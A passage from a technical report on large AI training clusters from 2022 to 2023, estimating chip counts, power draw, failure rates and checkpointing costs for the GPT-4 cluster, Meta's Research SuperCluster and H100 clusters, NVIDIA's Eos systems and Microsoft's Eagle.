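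Whatever the exact number of GPUs, the main engineering problem was synchronization. Microsoft explains that no GPU can start its next portion of work until all of them have finished exchanging results, a step called allreduce. One slow cable or faulty GPU can therefore delay the entire cluster.

The leaked layout indicates roughly how much data had to move. Metaverse Imagen lists 8-way tensor parallelism and 15-way pipeline parallelism, so one copy of the model occupied 120 GPUs, or 15 servers. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs could hold 208 copies. If the model had 1.8 trillion parameters spread evenly, each GPU held 15 billion of them and produced 30 gigabytes of 16-bit changes to them per batch.

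The GPUs holding the same part of the model in all 208 copies then had to add up their changes. In a common method, they form a ring and pass partial sums around it. Each GPU sends about 60 gigabytes, almost twice the size of its own data, which takes at least 2.4 seconds per batch over a single 200-gigabit network card. Engineers can reduce the delay by starting the exchange while the GPUs are still computing.

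The network was also unusually large. Chappell said that the suppliers of the GPUs and the network equipment had never tested their products at this scale, and that nobody knew for sure whether the hardware would hold up. A rough calculation suggests why the scale was untested. The InfiniBand switches commonly used with A100s had 40 ports, and a three-level tree of them can connect at most 16,000 network cards at full speed. With one card per GPU, 25,000 A100s exceed that limit, so Microsoft would have needed bigger switches, several parallel networks or fewer links near the top of the tree. Microsoft has not published the design. According to Phil Waymouth, a Microsoft director who helped negotiate the deal with OpenAI, the company added GPUs and extended the network in stages to see how far it could go.

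Breakdowns are routine in a cluster of this size. If each of 3,125 eight-GPU servers fails once in five years on average, one of them fails about every 14 hours. Each failure stops a synchronized run, which resumes from its last saved state once the server is replaced. If each failure set the run back an hour, the run would lose about 7% of its time.

Accounts of how often this happened to GPT-4 seem to conflict. According to Metaverse Imagen's repost, an "absurd number of failures" caused extremely low utilization. OpenAI called the run "unprecedentedly stable", "for us at least", in its GPT-4 announcement, which is reproduced in TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks*. Both may be true if OpenAI's earlier runs had gone worse.

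Utilization of 32% to 36% was not especially low for A100s. Narayanan and colleagues' short tests on Selene come to 32% to 39%, excluding repeated calculations, and were not exposed to three months of hardware faults. OpenAI's V100s had reached only 20% with GPT-3.

Synchronization also complicated the power supply, because thousands of GPUs start and pause together. Guthrie compared the effect to switching on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner in the same kitchen at once. To prevent outages, Microsoft changed how it positioned servers on the racks, according to Bass.

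### 19, 21 or 24 megawatts

Microsoft never gave a power figure for the cluster. Three estimates are close to one another:

| Estimate | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published formula | 24 MW | 25,000 × 400 watts × 2.03 × a PUE of 1.18 |
| Epoch AI's dataset | 21 MW | Matches a multiplier of 1.82 and a PUE of 1.17 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | about 19 MW | Two data halls of one building |

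The first two results differ mainly in the multiplier for equipment other than the GPUs. The older value, 2.03, suits A100 clusters better, so 24 MW is the better result here.

The 19 MW figure may not cover the same equipment. If it refers to the computing equipment alone, adding cooling and electrical losses at a PUE of 1.18 brings it to 22 MW. At the A100 server's maximum of about 810 watts per GPU, 19 MW would supply about 23,400 A100s. This could support the chip count if SemiAnalysis took the power figure from the capacity of the halls, but not if it multiplied the chip count by an assumed power per chip.

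Less favorable assumptions give higher power estimates. Huang's comparison allowed 15 MW for 8,000 H100-generation GPUs, 2.7 times what the chips alone would draw. The same ratio would put the GPT-4 cluster at 27 MW, and Epoch AI's allowances for network equipment and hot days would raise that to about 32 MW.

All of these figures describe the capacity that the site needed. The average draw during training was probably much lower. If that draw exceeded the chips' rated power by the same proportion as in GPT-3's training, 25,000 A100s would have drawn about 12 MW, including cooling.

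Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Iowa site as the place where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, without mentioning GPT-4. This does not conflict with GPT-4 having been trained there too, because OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had designed a supercomputer with Azure over the previous two years and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as the system's first "test run", before using it for GPT-4.

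### 19,200 used A100s

In October 2026, used A100 servers with a total of 19,200 GPUs appeared on eBay. One observer who tracks Microsoft's supercomputers thinks they may have come from the Iowa machine.

It is fairly certain that the listed servers came from Microsoft, because the parts list includes a network card designed for Azure. The link to Iowa is weaker because it rests largely on the seller's warehouse being in neighboring Minnesota. The number of GPUs is also unclear. One listing describes 300 racks with four eight-GPU servers each, or 9,600 GPUs, which is half of the reported total. An article from the seller's parent company has 21,000 GPUs in its title.

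Some details fit the GPT-4 cluster. Each server had eight A100s and eight 200-gigabit InfiniBand cards, four times the network capacity per server of OpenAI's V100 machine. Some of the GPUs had 40 gigabytes of memory and others 80, as one might expect in a cluster that Microsoft had enlarged in stages. Having many 40-gigabyte GPUs would also help explain the long pipeline in the leaked layout, since each GPU's share of the parameters alone would take up 30 gigabytes.

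But Microsoft had many other A100s. Its Voyager cluster entered the TOP500 list in November 2021, and the company also rented A100 servers to cloud customers. A reseller could easily have combined equipment from several clusters. If all the servers did come from the GPT-4 machine, then it had at least roughly 20,000 GPUs, but they would not account for the rest of the 25,000.

### How certain the main facts are

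| Question | Best answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | About 25,000 A100s | High for "tens of thousands", moderate for 25,000 |
| Place | West Des Moines, Iowa | High for the area, low for the building |
| Date | In use by spring 2022 | High for the year, moderate for the month |

Epoch AI dates the cluster to April 30, 2022. It reasons that training ended in August after about three months, so the cluster must have been running by late May. OpenAI said it spent six months refining GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, which is consistent with training ending in August or September. The test run with GPT-3.5 took place about a year before the release, so at least part of the cluster was working by around March 2022.

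Microsoft's article is good evidence for the cluster's location, and the SemiAnalysis account matches it. Only SemiAnalysis narrows the location to two halls of a particular building. Epoch AI lists Des Moines but marks the location as uncertain.

The chip count matters most for ranking the largest clusters, because the GPT-4 cluster's narrow lead over Frontier in 8-bit depends on it. Frontier's peak in that format equals that of about 23,100 A100s, so an overestimate of just 8% in the chip count would reverse the order.

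## 2022 to early 2024: Meta's clusters and the Llama models

Meta disclosed far more about its clusters than Microsoft and OpenAI did about the machine that trained GPT-4. It published chip counts, network designs and failure rates, and its papers on the Llama language models list the hardware used for most of the training runs. These disclosures make it possible to compare the size of Meta's clusters with the size of its training runs. Training LLaMA, the first of these models, used about an eighth of Meta's largest A100 cluster, while training Llama 3.1 used up to two-thirds of a larger H100 cluster.

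| Model | Run size | Cluster | Installed size | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–2022 | 992 A100 | Rented from Microsoft | – | – |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100 | Research SuperCluster | 16,000 A100 | 13% |
| Llama 2 70B, 2023 | probably about 2,000 A100 | Research SuperCluster | 16,000 A100 | about 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | Ethernet cluster | 24,576 H100 | up to 67% |

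### The Research SuperCluster

When Meta announced the Research SuperCluster in January 2022, the cluster had 760 of NVIDIA's standard A100 servers, with 6,080 GPUs in total. Meta planned to reach 16,000 GPUs during 2022 and expected the finished machine to be the world's fastest AI supercomputer. On May 18, 2023, Meta (2023) announced that the expansion was complete, with 2,000 servers and 16,000 A100s. The last GPUs may have gone into service some months before the announcement.

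Both announcements give the full cluster's performance as almost 5 exaflops. This is the ordinary 16-bit peak without sparsity, unlike the figure NVIDIA published for Selene, since 16,000 GPUs × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per GPU is 5.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The cluster did not rank first, because Frontier had almost three times that peak from May 2022, and outside estimates put the GPT-4 cluster's peak more than 50% higher than Meta's.

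Meta also had a smaller A100 cluster of the same design. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes both, calling the 16,000-GPU cluster RSC-1 and the 8,000-GPU cluster RSC-2. Researchers used RSC-2 mainly for computer vision. The two ran separately, so their combined 24,000 GPUs should not count as one cluster.

In both clusters, each GPU had its own 200-gigabit InfiniBand card. The servers were arranged in groups of twenty. Within a group, GPUs in the same position in their servers shared a switch, so they could exchange data without going through the upper level of the network, which connected the groups. The upper level had enough capacity for all the GPUs to communicate at full speed.

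The network could have supported very large runs, but hundreds of researchers' projects competed for the GPUs. RSC-1 received an average of 7,200 jobs a day over the 11 months that Kokolis and colleagues studied, and 83% of its capacity was in use. More than 90% of jobs used less than one server, and they took less than 10% of the GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took 66% of it. The largest jobs, which used about 4,096 GPUs, or a quarter of the cluster, were less than 1% of all jobs but took 12% of the GPU time. The engineers thought an urgent project might get two-thirds of the machine, about 12,000 GPUs, for a short time.

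### OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2

OPT-175B was Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, with the same number of parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on 992 A100s. These GPUs belonged to Microsoft, according to its *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation*. An estimate of Meta's own clusters based on the OPT paper would therefore have counted Microsoft's GPUs and missed Facebook's 22,000 V100s. The run lasted from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022 (Lockwood, *OPT 175B*), so it ended before Meta announced the Research SuperCluster. Meta later rented a dedicated Azure cluster of 5,400 A100s, nearly as many as the Research SuperCluster had at first.

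Meta did use the Research SuperCluster for LLaMA. The largest version, with 65 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 A100s, each of which processed about 380 tokens per second, according to Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*. At that speed, 1.4 trillion tokens take 21 days:

1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (2,048 × 380) ≈ 1.8 million seconds

Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the utilization was 48%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a utilization of 49%. The run used 13% of the finished cluster. If it happened before the expansion was finished, its share was higher, but at most about a third, because the cluster started with 6,080 GPUs.

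Meta published the GPU time for Llama 2 but not the number of GPUs used. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,720,320 GPU-hours for the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. That is exactly 35 days on 2,048 GPUs. The totals for the other three versions are also exact multiples of 2,048 GPU-hours, which suggests that Meta used 2,048 GPUs or a simple fraction of that number, such as 1,024.

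Meta trained the Llama 2 models on its Research SuperCluster, where each GPU could draw 400 watts, and on a production cluster, part of the infrastructure behind its own services, where the limit was 350 watts. The energy table in the Llama 2 paper lists 350 watts only for the 34-billion-parameter version, so Meta probably trained that version on the production cluster. The production cluster used Ethernet, the ordinary data-center network, with an addition called RoCE that lets a network card read and write another server's memory directly. The researchers found that this network scaled almost as well as the more expensive InfiniBand up to 2,000 GPUs.

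Runs of this size were new to Meta's production engineers. According to Meta (2025), its AI clusters had about 4,000 GPUs when large language models took off in 2022, but a typical job used only 128. Within a few weeks, the engineers had to support jobs on 2,000 GPUs and then 4,000.

### Two clusters of 24,576 H100s

In March 2024, Meta (2024) announced two new clusters with 24,576 H100s each, one connected by Ethernet and the other by InfiniBand. Each had a peak 16-bit performance of 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, almost five times that of the Research SuperCluster.

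Meta built both because neither type of network was a safe choice. Meta (2024) explains that its Ethernet clusters fitted into the production environment but had never exceeded 4,000 GPUs. Its InfiniBand clusters had reached 16,000, but they were research machines, poorly integrated with production and designed for older GPUs. The engineers designed the new Ethernet cluster to be quick to build and the InfiniBand cluster to give every GPU full-speed connections to all the others. They planned to use the experience from both to choose networks for later clusters.

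The power supply of a single building set the size of each cluster. Meta describes a typical building's capacity as "low 10s of megawatts". The 24,576 chips alone could draw 17.2 MW. Applying the 1.82 multiplier for H100 servers gives about 31 MW for the computing equipment before cooling, which fits Meta's description. Meta later emptied five data-center buildings to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s.

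Meta's announcements don't give the location of either building. If the two clusters are on the same campus, they would count as one site with 49,152 H100s in a ranking by single site. Without that information, it is safer to count them separately.

#### The Ethernet network

The Ethernet cluster has three levels, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

- a rack holds two servers, or 16 GPUs, and one switch;
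- 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 GPUs, which can all communicate at full speed;
- eight pods form the cluster of 24,576 GPUs.

The network has much less capacity between pods than within them. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, but the links between pods can carry only a seventh of the data the GPUs could send. If all the GPUs in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 57 gigabits (7 gigabytes) per second.

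Engineers worked around this by controlling which traffic had to leave a pod. For most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, they used 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server and a 16-stage pipeline across 16 servers. One copy of the model therefore took up 128 GPUs, and a pod could hold 24 copies. Only data-parallel traffic between copies had to cross between pods. This traffic tolerates slow links best, because a GPU can fetch the parameters for the next layer while still computing the current one. Tensor parallelism can't hide delays this way, since each calculation needs the results of the one before it.

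This works only if the scheduling software places the work correctly. @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), an article by Meta engineers, describes how the scheduler reserves GPUs in fixed blocks, for example two servers in every rack, so that neighboring parts of the model end up close together. Before Meta made such changes, communication in its large clusters ran at between 10% and 90% of the expected speed, and afterward it stayed above 90%.

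Ethernet switches normally send all the data in one connection along the same route. Training produces a few connections that each carry a lot of data, so some routes can become overloaded while others stay nearly empty. To prevent this, Meta's software divided the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams, which the switches spread over different routes.

Meta says it tuned the two clusters to perform equally well on large language models. It trained the smaller Llama 3 models on the InfiniBand cluster and the largest on the Ethernet cluster, so the weaker links between pods evidently did not prevent a very large training run. Meta (2024) says Ethernet now connects most of its AI capacity.

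#### The run on 16,384 GPUs

Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16,384 of the Ethernet cluster's GPUs, eight times as many as LLaMA. Utilization fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because the batch size stayed the same, leaving each copy of the model less work between exchanges. Doubling the number of GPUs made training about 1.86 times as fast. In a later stage, which trained the model to handle texts of up to about 131,000 tokens, engineers also divided each text among 16 GPUs, a method called context parallelism, and utilization was 38%. Higher midday temperatures helped cause a daily variation of 1% to 2% in training speed.

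The planned training compute was 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 70 times that of LLaMA 65B and 1.8 times the leaked estimate for GPT-4. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 GPUs would take 67 days without interruptions. Using fewer GPUs for part of the run would lengthen it.

Meta doesn't explain why the run left a third of the cluster free. One likely reason is that a large job needs spare servers to replace any that fail, as Meta says of its clusters in general. Another is that 16,384 is a power of two, so it divides easily among the different forms of parallelism. The remaining 8,192 GPUs were also enough for other substantial work.

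#### Were the clusters running in 2023?

In 2025, Meta wrote that it had built both clusters "in late 2023" and that they were among the largest in the world that year. The engineers' article from September 2024 also dates the Ethernet cluster to 2023. Neither source gives the date of the first training run on either cluster. The earliest confirmation of use is the March 2024 announcement, which describes the training of Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster as "ongoing".

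Both clusters were therefore probably in place by the end of 2023, and the evidence is a little stronger for the Ethernet cluster. But a company may call a cluster "built" while engineers are still testing its network. Meta's statements don't show whether either cluster had passed Epoch AI's 80% threshold by December 31.

### How failures limit the size of a run

Kokolis and colleagues measured how often failures stopped synchronized runs on more than 128 GPUs. They found 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. One possible reason is that the work on RSC-1 put more strain on its GPUs, which technicians replaced about three times as often as those on RSC-2.

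A single server on RSC-1 would run for an average of 154 days between failures. If servers fail independently, their failure rates add up. For *N* servers that each fail at a rate of *r* per day, the average time between failures is

*M* = 1/(*Nr*)

Doubling *N* halves *M*. At the RSC-1 rate, *M* is 1/(512 × 0.0065) = 0.30 days, or 7.2 hours, for 512 servers (4,096 GPUs) and 3.6 hours for 1,024 servers.

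| GPUs | Time between failures at RSC-1's rate | At RSC-2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 80 hours |
| 2,048 | 14 hours | 40 hours |
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 20 hours |
| 8,192 | 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | 38 minutes |

The chance of a full day without a failure is *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup>, where *Nr* is the expected number of failures per day. At RSC-1's failure rate, the chance is 44% for 1,024 GPUs but less than two in a million for 16,384.

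Job records on RSC-1 matched the formula from 32 GPUs up to about 4,000, the largest jobs available, so the values for larger jobs are projections. The paper's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs is inconsistent with its other results. The measured rate implies 29 hours, and the paper elsewhere gives about 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

Failures are not fully independent in practice, because a faulty driver or a few bad network links can cause many of them in a short period. As a result, the monthly average failure rate on RSC-1 varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. Some servers also failed repeatedly. Engineers found 24 of these "lemon" servers on RSC-1, 1.2% of the total. Removing the lemons from both clusters cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Maintenance can therefore considerably lengthen the time between failures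 without changing the number of chips.

#### 419 unexpected stops in 54 days

Llama 3.1's training on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted 466 times over 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, compared with the 1.8 hours projected from RSC-1 and the 5.0 hours implied by RSC-2's rate.

Dividing by the number of servers makes it possible to compare runs of different sizes:

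| Run or cluster | Servers | Failures counted | Failures per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 124 | about 105 in two months | about 14 |
| RSC-1 | about 2,000 | 11 months of jobs | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| RSC-2 | about 1,000 | 11 months of jobs | 2.3 |

The rate for Llama 3.1 assumes that all 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout. It also includes 54 stops due to software bugs, while the OPT count covers only hardware failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that BLOOM, a language model trained on 384 GPUs, had one or two GPU failures a week. That is about three to six per 1,000 server-days, which is in the same range. The Llama 3.1 run thus stopped so often because it was large, not because its servers were unusually unreliable.

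GPUs and their memory caused most of the unexpected stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives their share as 58.7%, which appears too low because its breakdown lists 148 stops due to faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, when 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. Correcting it raises the share for GPUs and their memory to 64%. Network switches and cables caused another 8%.

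### Saving and restarting

Engineers save checkpoints during a training run so that it can resume from a saved state after a failure. More frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat, but the GPUs may have to pause during each save.

The best interval balances these two costs. Suppose that each save takes time *w*, that the interval between saves is *t*, and that failures occur every *M* on average. Saving adds about *w*/*t* to the training time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work costs about *t*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

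*t* = √(2*wM*)

For a 4,096-GPU job on RSC-1, the mean time between failures, *M*, is 433 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes five minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 433), or about 66 minutes. Large jobs on Meta's A100 clusters typically saved about once an hour.

Kokolis and colleagues also estimate the share of time left for useful training. With a restart time of *u* and no wait for free GPUs, it is approximately

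[1 − (*u* + *t*/2)/*M*] / (1 + *w*/*t*)

The next table applies this to RSC-1's failure rate, with a restart time of five minutes and the best interval in each case.

| GPUs | Useful time if a save takes 5 minutes | If a save takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,096 | 85% | 96% |
| 8,192 | 79% | 94% |
| 16,384 | 70% | 90% |

Slow checkpoints were acceptable for the runs of 2022, but at 16,384 GPUs they would have wasted almost a third of the cluster's time. The engineers concluded that for a job on 12,000 GPUs to spend 90% of its time productively, they would have to either save each checkpoint in about ten seconds or reduce failures to about 1 per 1,000 server-days, less than a sixth of RSC-1's rate.

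Meta made saving checkpoints much faster. The storage system for Llama 3.1 had 7,500 servers and could write 2 terabytes per second continuously, or 7 in short bursts. If a checkpoint took 13.8 bytes per parameter, as it did for Narayanan and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, one for the 405-billion-parameter model would be about 5.6 terabytes. Writing it would take about three seconds at the sustained speed and less than a second at the highest speed. Meta reported more than 90% useful training time for the run. According to the formula, that would be impossible with five-minute saves, even at the run's lower failure rate.

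Automation helped as well. During OPT's two months of training, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the servers and removed the suspect ones before resuming from a checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in a run that used 124 at a time. At OPT's top speed, Lockwood's total of 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would have taken about 34 days, little more than half the actual duration. Hardware failures caused only part of the delay. The model's error also shot up at times, and the researchers had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Llama 3.1 needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days, despite about four times as many unexpected stops as OPT.

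Every restart also takes time, so faster saves alone don't remove the limit on size. At RSC-1's failure rate, a run on 131,072 GPUs would stop every 14 minutes, and five-minute restarts alone would take up more than a third of the time. Kokolis and colleagues therefore argue that larger runs need software that can tolerate the loss of a server without restarting the whole job.

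## 2023: H100 clusters and training across several sites

NVIDIA's H100 became available in large numbers in 2023. Tesla, NVIDIA and Microsoft began using clusters of at least 10,000 H100s that year, in addition to Meta's two. Cloud providers advertised even larger clusters, but the sizes they gave were usually the maximum their networks could support. Google, which had its own chips, trained its largest model in several data centers at once.

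### What the H100 added

The H100's arithmetic improved far more than its memory capacity or its connections:

| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 990 | 3.2 |
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 624 | 1,979 | 3.2 |
| Largest memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Links inside the server (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Network card per GPU (gigabits per second) | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
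| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |

Each H100 finished its calculations sooner than an A100 but had to exchange about as much data, so communication was more likely to delay it. The H100 could also multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, whereas the A100's only 8-bit format was for integers. Floating-point numbers cover a much wider range, which makes 8-bit training easier.

NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* calculates that 10,752 H100s would train a model of GPT-3's size 73 times as fast as 512 A100s. The H100 cluster has 21 times as many GPUs, so each H100 was about 3.5 times as fast as an A100, on a benchmark for which NVIDIA had tuned its software. Meta's gain was smaller: each H100 performed 400 trillion operations per second in training Llama 3.1, about 2.7 times as many as each A100 had in training LLaMA.

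### Tesla's 10,000 GPUs

In late August 2023, Tesla switched on a cluster of about 10,000 H100s to train its self-driving software. Tim Zaman, an engineering manager at the company, confirmed this (Wodecki, 2023, *Tesla Self-Driving Tech Powered by Nvidia AI Chips*). On an earnings call in October, Tesla told investors that it had "recently completed" the cluster (transcript in AllMind, 2023, *Q3 2023 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*), so perhaps only part of it was working in August.

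Tesla published no benchmark, so the only source for the count is the company itself. Its claim is still good evidence, because an engineer responsible for such systems gave the figure and the company repeated it to investors. The cluster's 16-bit peak was 9.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about 27% above the outside estimate for the GPT-4 cluster. Based on the multiplier for H100 servers, its computing equipment would have needed about 13 MW.

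### The MLPerf record

MLPerf's training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. The GPT-3 test starts from a saved state and covers only a small part of the full training, so that a large cluster can finish in minutes.

In November 2023, NVIDIA and Microsoft each submitted a benchmark run on 10,752 H100s. NVIDIA's run took 3.92 minutes and Microsoft's took 4.01. NVIDIA describes the two systems as entirely different, so at least two clusters of this size existed. Microsoft used 1,344 virtual machines with eight GPUs each, connected by InfiniBand, and loaded 2.4 terabytes of saved state at the start of its run.

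These results prove that more than 10,000 GPUs worked together on one language model, which a press release about a planned cluster can't do. They don't show that the clusters could keep running for months. At the failure rate of Meta's largest A100 cluster, a cluster of 1,344 servers would have a server failure about every 2.7 hours, so a four-minute run would have only about a 2% chance of being interrupted.

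NVIDIA set its previous record of 10.9 minutes in June, using 3,584 H100s. In November it used three times as many GPUs and finished 2.8 times as fast, which it called 93% efficiency. Some of the gain came from better software, so adding GPUs alone must have been less efficient than that.

NVIDIA also projected that its 10,752 GPUs could complete a full training run in eight days. *Acing the Test* attributes this to the full GPT-3 data set, but NVIDIA's technical account assumes 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as OpenAI used. The projection implies the following speed per GPU:

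6 × 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (10,752 × 691,200 seconds) ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s

That is 53% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 26% of its 8-bit peak. NVIDIA reported 797 trillion operations per second per GPU in tests on 512 and 768 GPUs, so the GPUs were apparently about a third slower in the largest run. Even at the lower speed, training GPT-3 on OpenAI's original 300 billion tokens would take less than 16 hours, compared with about two weeks on 10,000 V100s.

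### Two machines named Eos

*Acing the Test* uses the name Eos for the 10,752-GPU cluster that ran NVIDIA's entry. The TOP500 list for the same month ranks a much smaller Eos ninth. When NVIDIA publicized the smaller machine in February 2024, reporters assumed it was the larger cluster and that NVIDIA had removed some of its GPUs.

NVIDIA's two Eos systems were separate clusters, so their GPU counts and test results should not be combined. Boyle's *NVIDIA Eos Revealed* describes the smaller one as having 576 servers with 4,608 H100s, and the post now carries a correction explaining that there are two systems. According to The Next Platform's *A Tale Of Two Nvidia Eos Supercomputers* (2024), the larger one is called Eos-DFW and is in a data center near Dallas run by the cloud company CoreWeave. NVIDIA's press office had not known about both.

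Boyle puts the smaller Eos at 18.4 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 4 petaflop/s per GPU, twice the H100's ordinary 8-bit rating, so the figure must assume sparsity. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the peak for 4,608 H100s is 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised figure.

NVIDIA also appears to have used only part of the smaller Eos for its TOP500 entry. The Next Platform estimated from the theoretical peak performance that the entry used about 3,160 GPUs. TOP500's *November 2023* (2023) lists 485,888 cores. If each of the H100's 132 processing units counts as a core, a server with eight H100s and two 56-core processors has 1,168 cores, and the listed total equals exactly 416 servers, or 3,328 GPUs.

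Eos-DFW never ran LINPACK, because NVIDIA put it to work immediately after the MLPerf tests. The Next Platform thought it would have been a clear fourth on the TOP500 list. If it had matched the speed per GPU of Microsoft's Eagle, it would have scored about 419 petaflop/s and come fifth, just behind Fugaku at 442.

### Eagle, a slice of a larger machine

Microsoft's Eagle entered the November 2023 TOP500 list in third place, the highest position a cloud system had reached. The company ran LINPACK on 14,400 H100s in 1,800 servers and scored 561.2 petaflop/s, about 66% of the theoretical 64-bit peak.

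The published details of the test support the figure of 14,400 GPUs. Solving LINPACK's *n* equations takes about (2/3)*n*<sup>3</sup> operations. TOP500 lists *n* as 11,796,480 for Eagle, so the test needed about 1.09 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At the measured speed, this takes 1,950 seconds, the duration Lockwood gives. The equations form a table of *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, which takes up 1.11 petabytes at eight bytes per number. Dividing the table among 14,400 GPUs puts 77 gigabytes on each, just under the H100's 80.

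Eagle's LINPACK test lasted about eight times as long as the MLPerf runs, but still little more than half an hour. It also measured 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Frontier scored more than twice as high as Eagle on LINPACK, but the two have almost the same 16-bit peak, 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and Eagle's 8-bit peak is twice Frontier's. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, so Eagle ranked third only among those entered.

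Eagle was almost certainly at one site. Data Center Dynamics reports that all its servers shared one InfiniBand network, and such networks rarely extend beyond a campus. Microsoft has not named the location or published a power figure. The computing equipment for 14,400 H100s would need about 18 MW before cooling.

The larger machine, which Microsoft was building to train OpenAI's next models, is much less well documented. In a May 2024 interview, Azure's Mark Russinovich said the 14,400 GPUs were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer" (*What runs GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot?*, transcribed by Cavanell, 2024). At the Build conference that month, he said Microsoft had run the test on "a slice of that infrastructure" while still bringing the machine online. Eagle's 14,400 GPUs are therefore a minimum for the end of 2023, but Microsoft never said how many more were working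 by then.

In the same talk, Russinovich described one InfiniBand network as covering "tens of thousands of servers". With eight GPUs in each server, that would mean at least 160,000 GPUs. He may have meant GPUs instead of servers, as Lockwood thinks he did in a similar remark about Azure's standard clusters. That fits the hardware better, because a three-level tree of the 64-port switches of Eagle's generation can connect at most 65,536 GPUs at full speed, or 8,192 servers.

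Russinovich also said that Microsoft was deploying the equivalent of five Eagles a month. That is 72,000 H100s, but Data Center Dynamics took him to mean the total across all of Microsoft's data centers, so the figure shows how fast the company's overall capacity was growing, not how large any single cluster was.

Lockwood, then a supercomputing researcher at Microsoft, wrote in November 2023 that Eagle was probably the largest H100 installation in the world. Four months later Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which it dates to late 2023. Eagle was therefore the largest in 2023 only among H100 clusters with a public benchmark result.

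### Clusters of "up to" 32,768 GPUs

Cloud providers advertised several larger clusters in 2023. Their figures are the maximum size each network could reach if a customer wanted it, and a provider can advertise that maximum before installing the GPUs.

| Offer or plan | Announced | GPUs | Known cluster of that size at one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A3 | May 2023 | up to 26,000 H100 | No, Google pooled several facilities |
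| Amazon P5 | July 2023 | up to 20,000 H100 | No |
| Oracle Supercluster | March 2023 | up to 32,768 A100 | No |
| Inflection | June 2023 | 22,000 H100 planned | No |

Google's network could "scale across" 26,000 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Data Center Dynamics reported that the system drew on multiple facilities, although several headlines treated it as a supercomputer of that size. Because it was not at a single site, it belongs in a ranking of cloud services rather than of sites.

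According to AIwire (2023), Google measured the 26 exaflops figure for its offer in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. An H100 reaches about 1 petaflop/s in TF32 only with sparsity, but it reaches the same speed in 16-bit without sparsity. The figure therefore also matches the 16-bit peak of 26,000 H100s without sparsity.

Amazon said its clusters were located in one "availability zone", which can contain several data centers. Such a zone is closer to a single site than Google's pool, but Amazon didn't say that any customer had 20,000 H100s in one zone.

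Oracle's 32,768 GPUs were A100s, in 4,096 servers. Their peak would have been 1.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about the same as that of Tesla's 10,000 H100s. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics wrote that xAI was believed to be renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle, but it did not say whether the GPUs were all at one site. Epoch AI lists Oracle's later offer of up to 131,072 newer GPUs as planned, and notes that it is uncertain whether Oracle will build the cluster.

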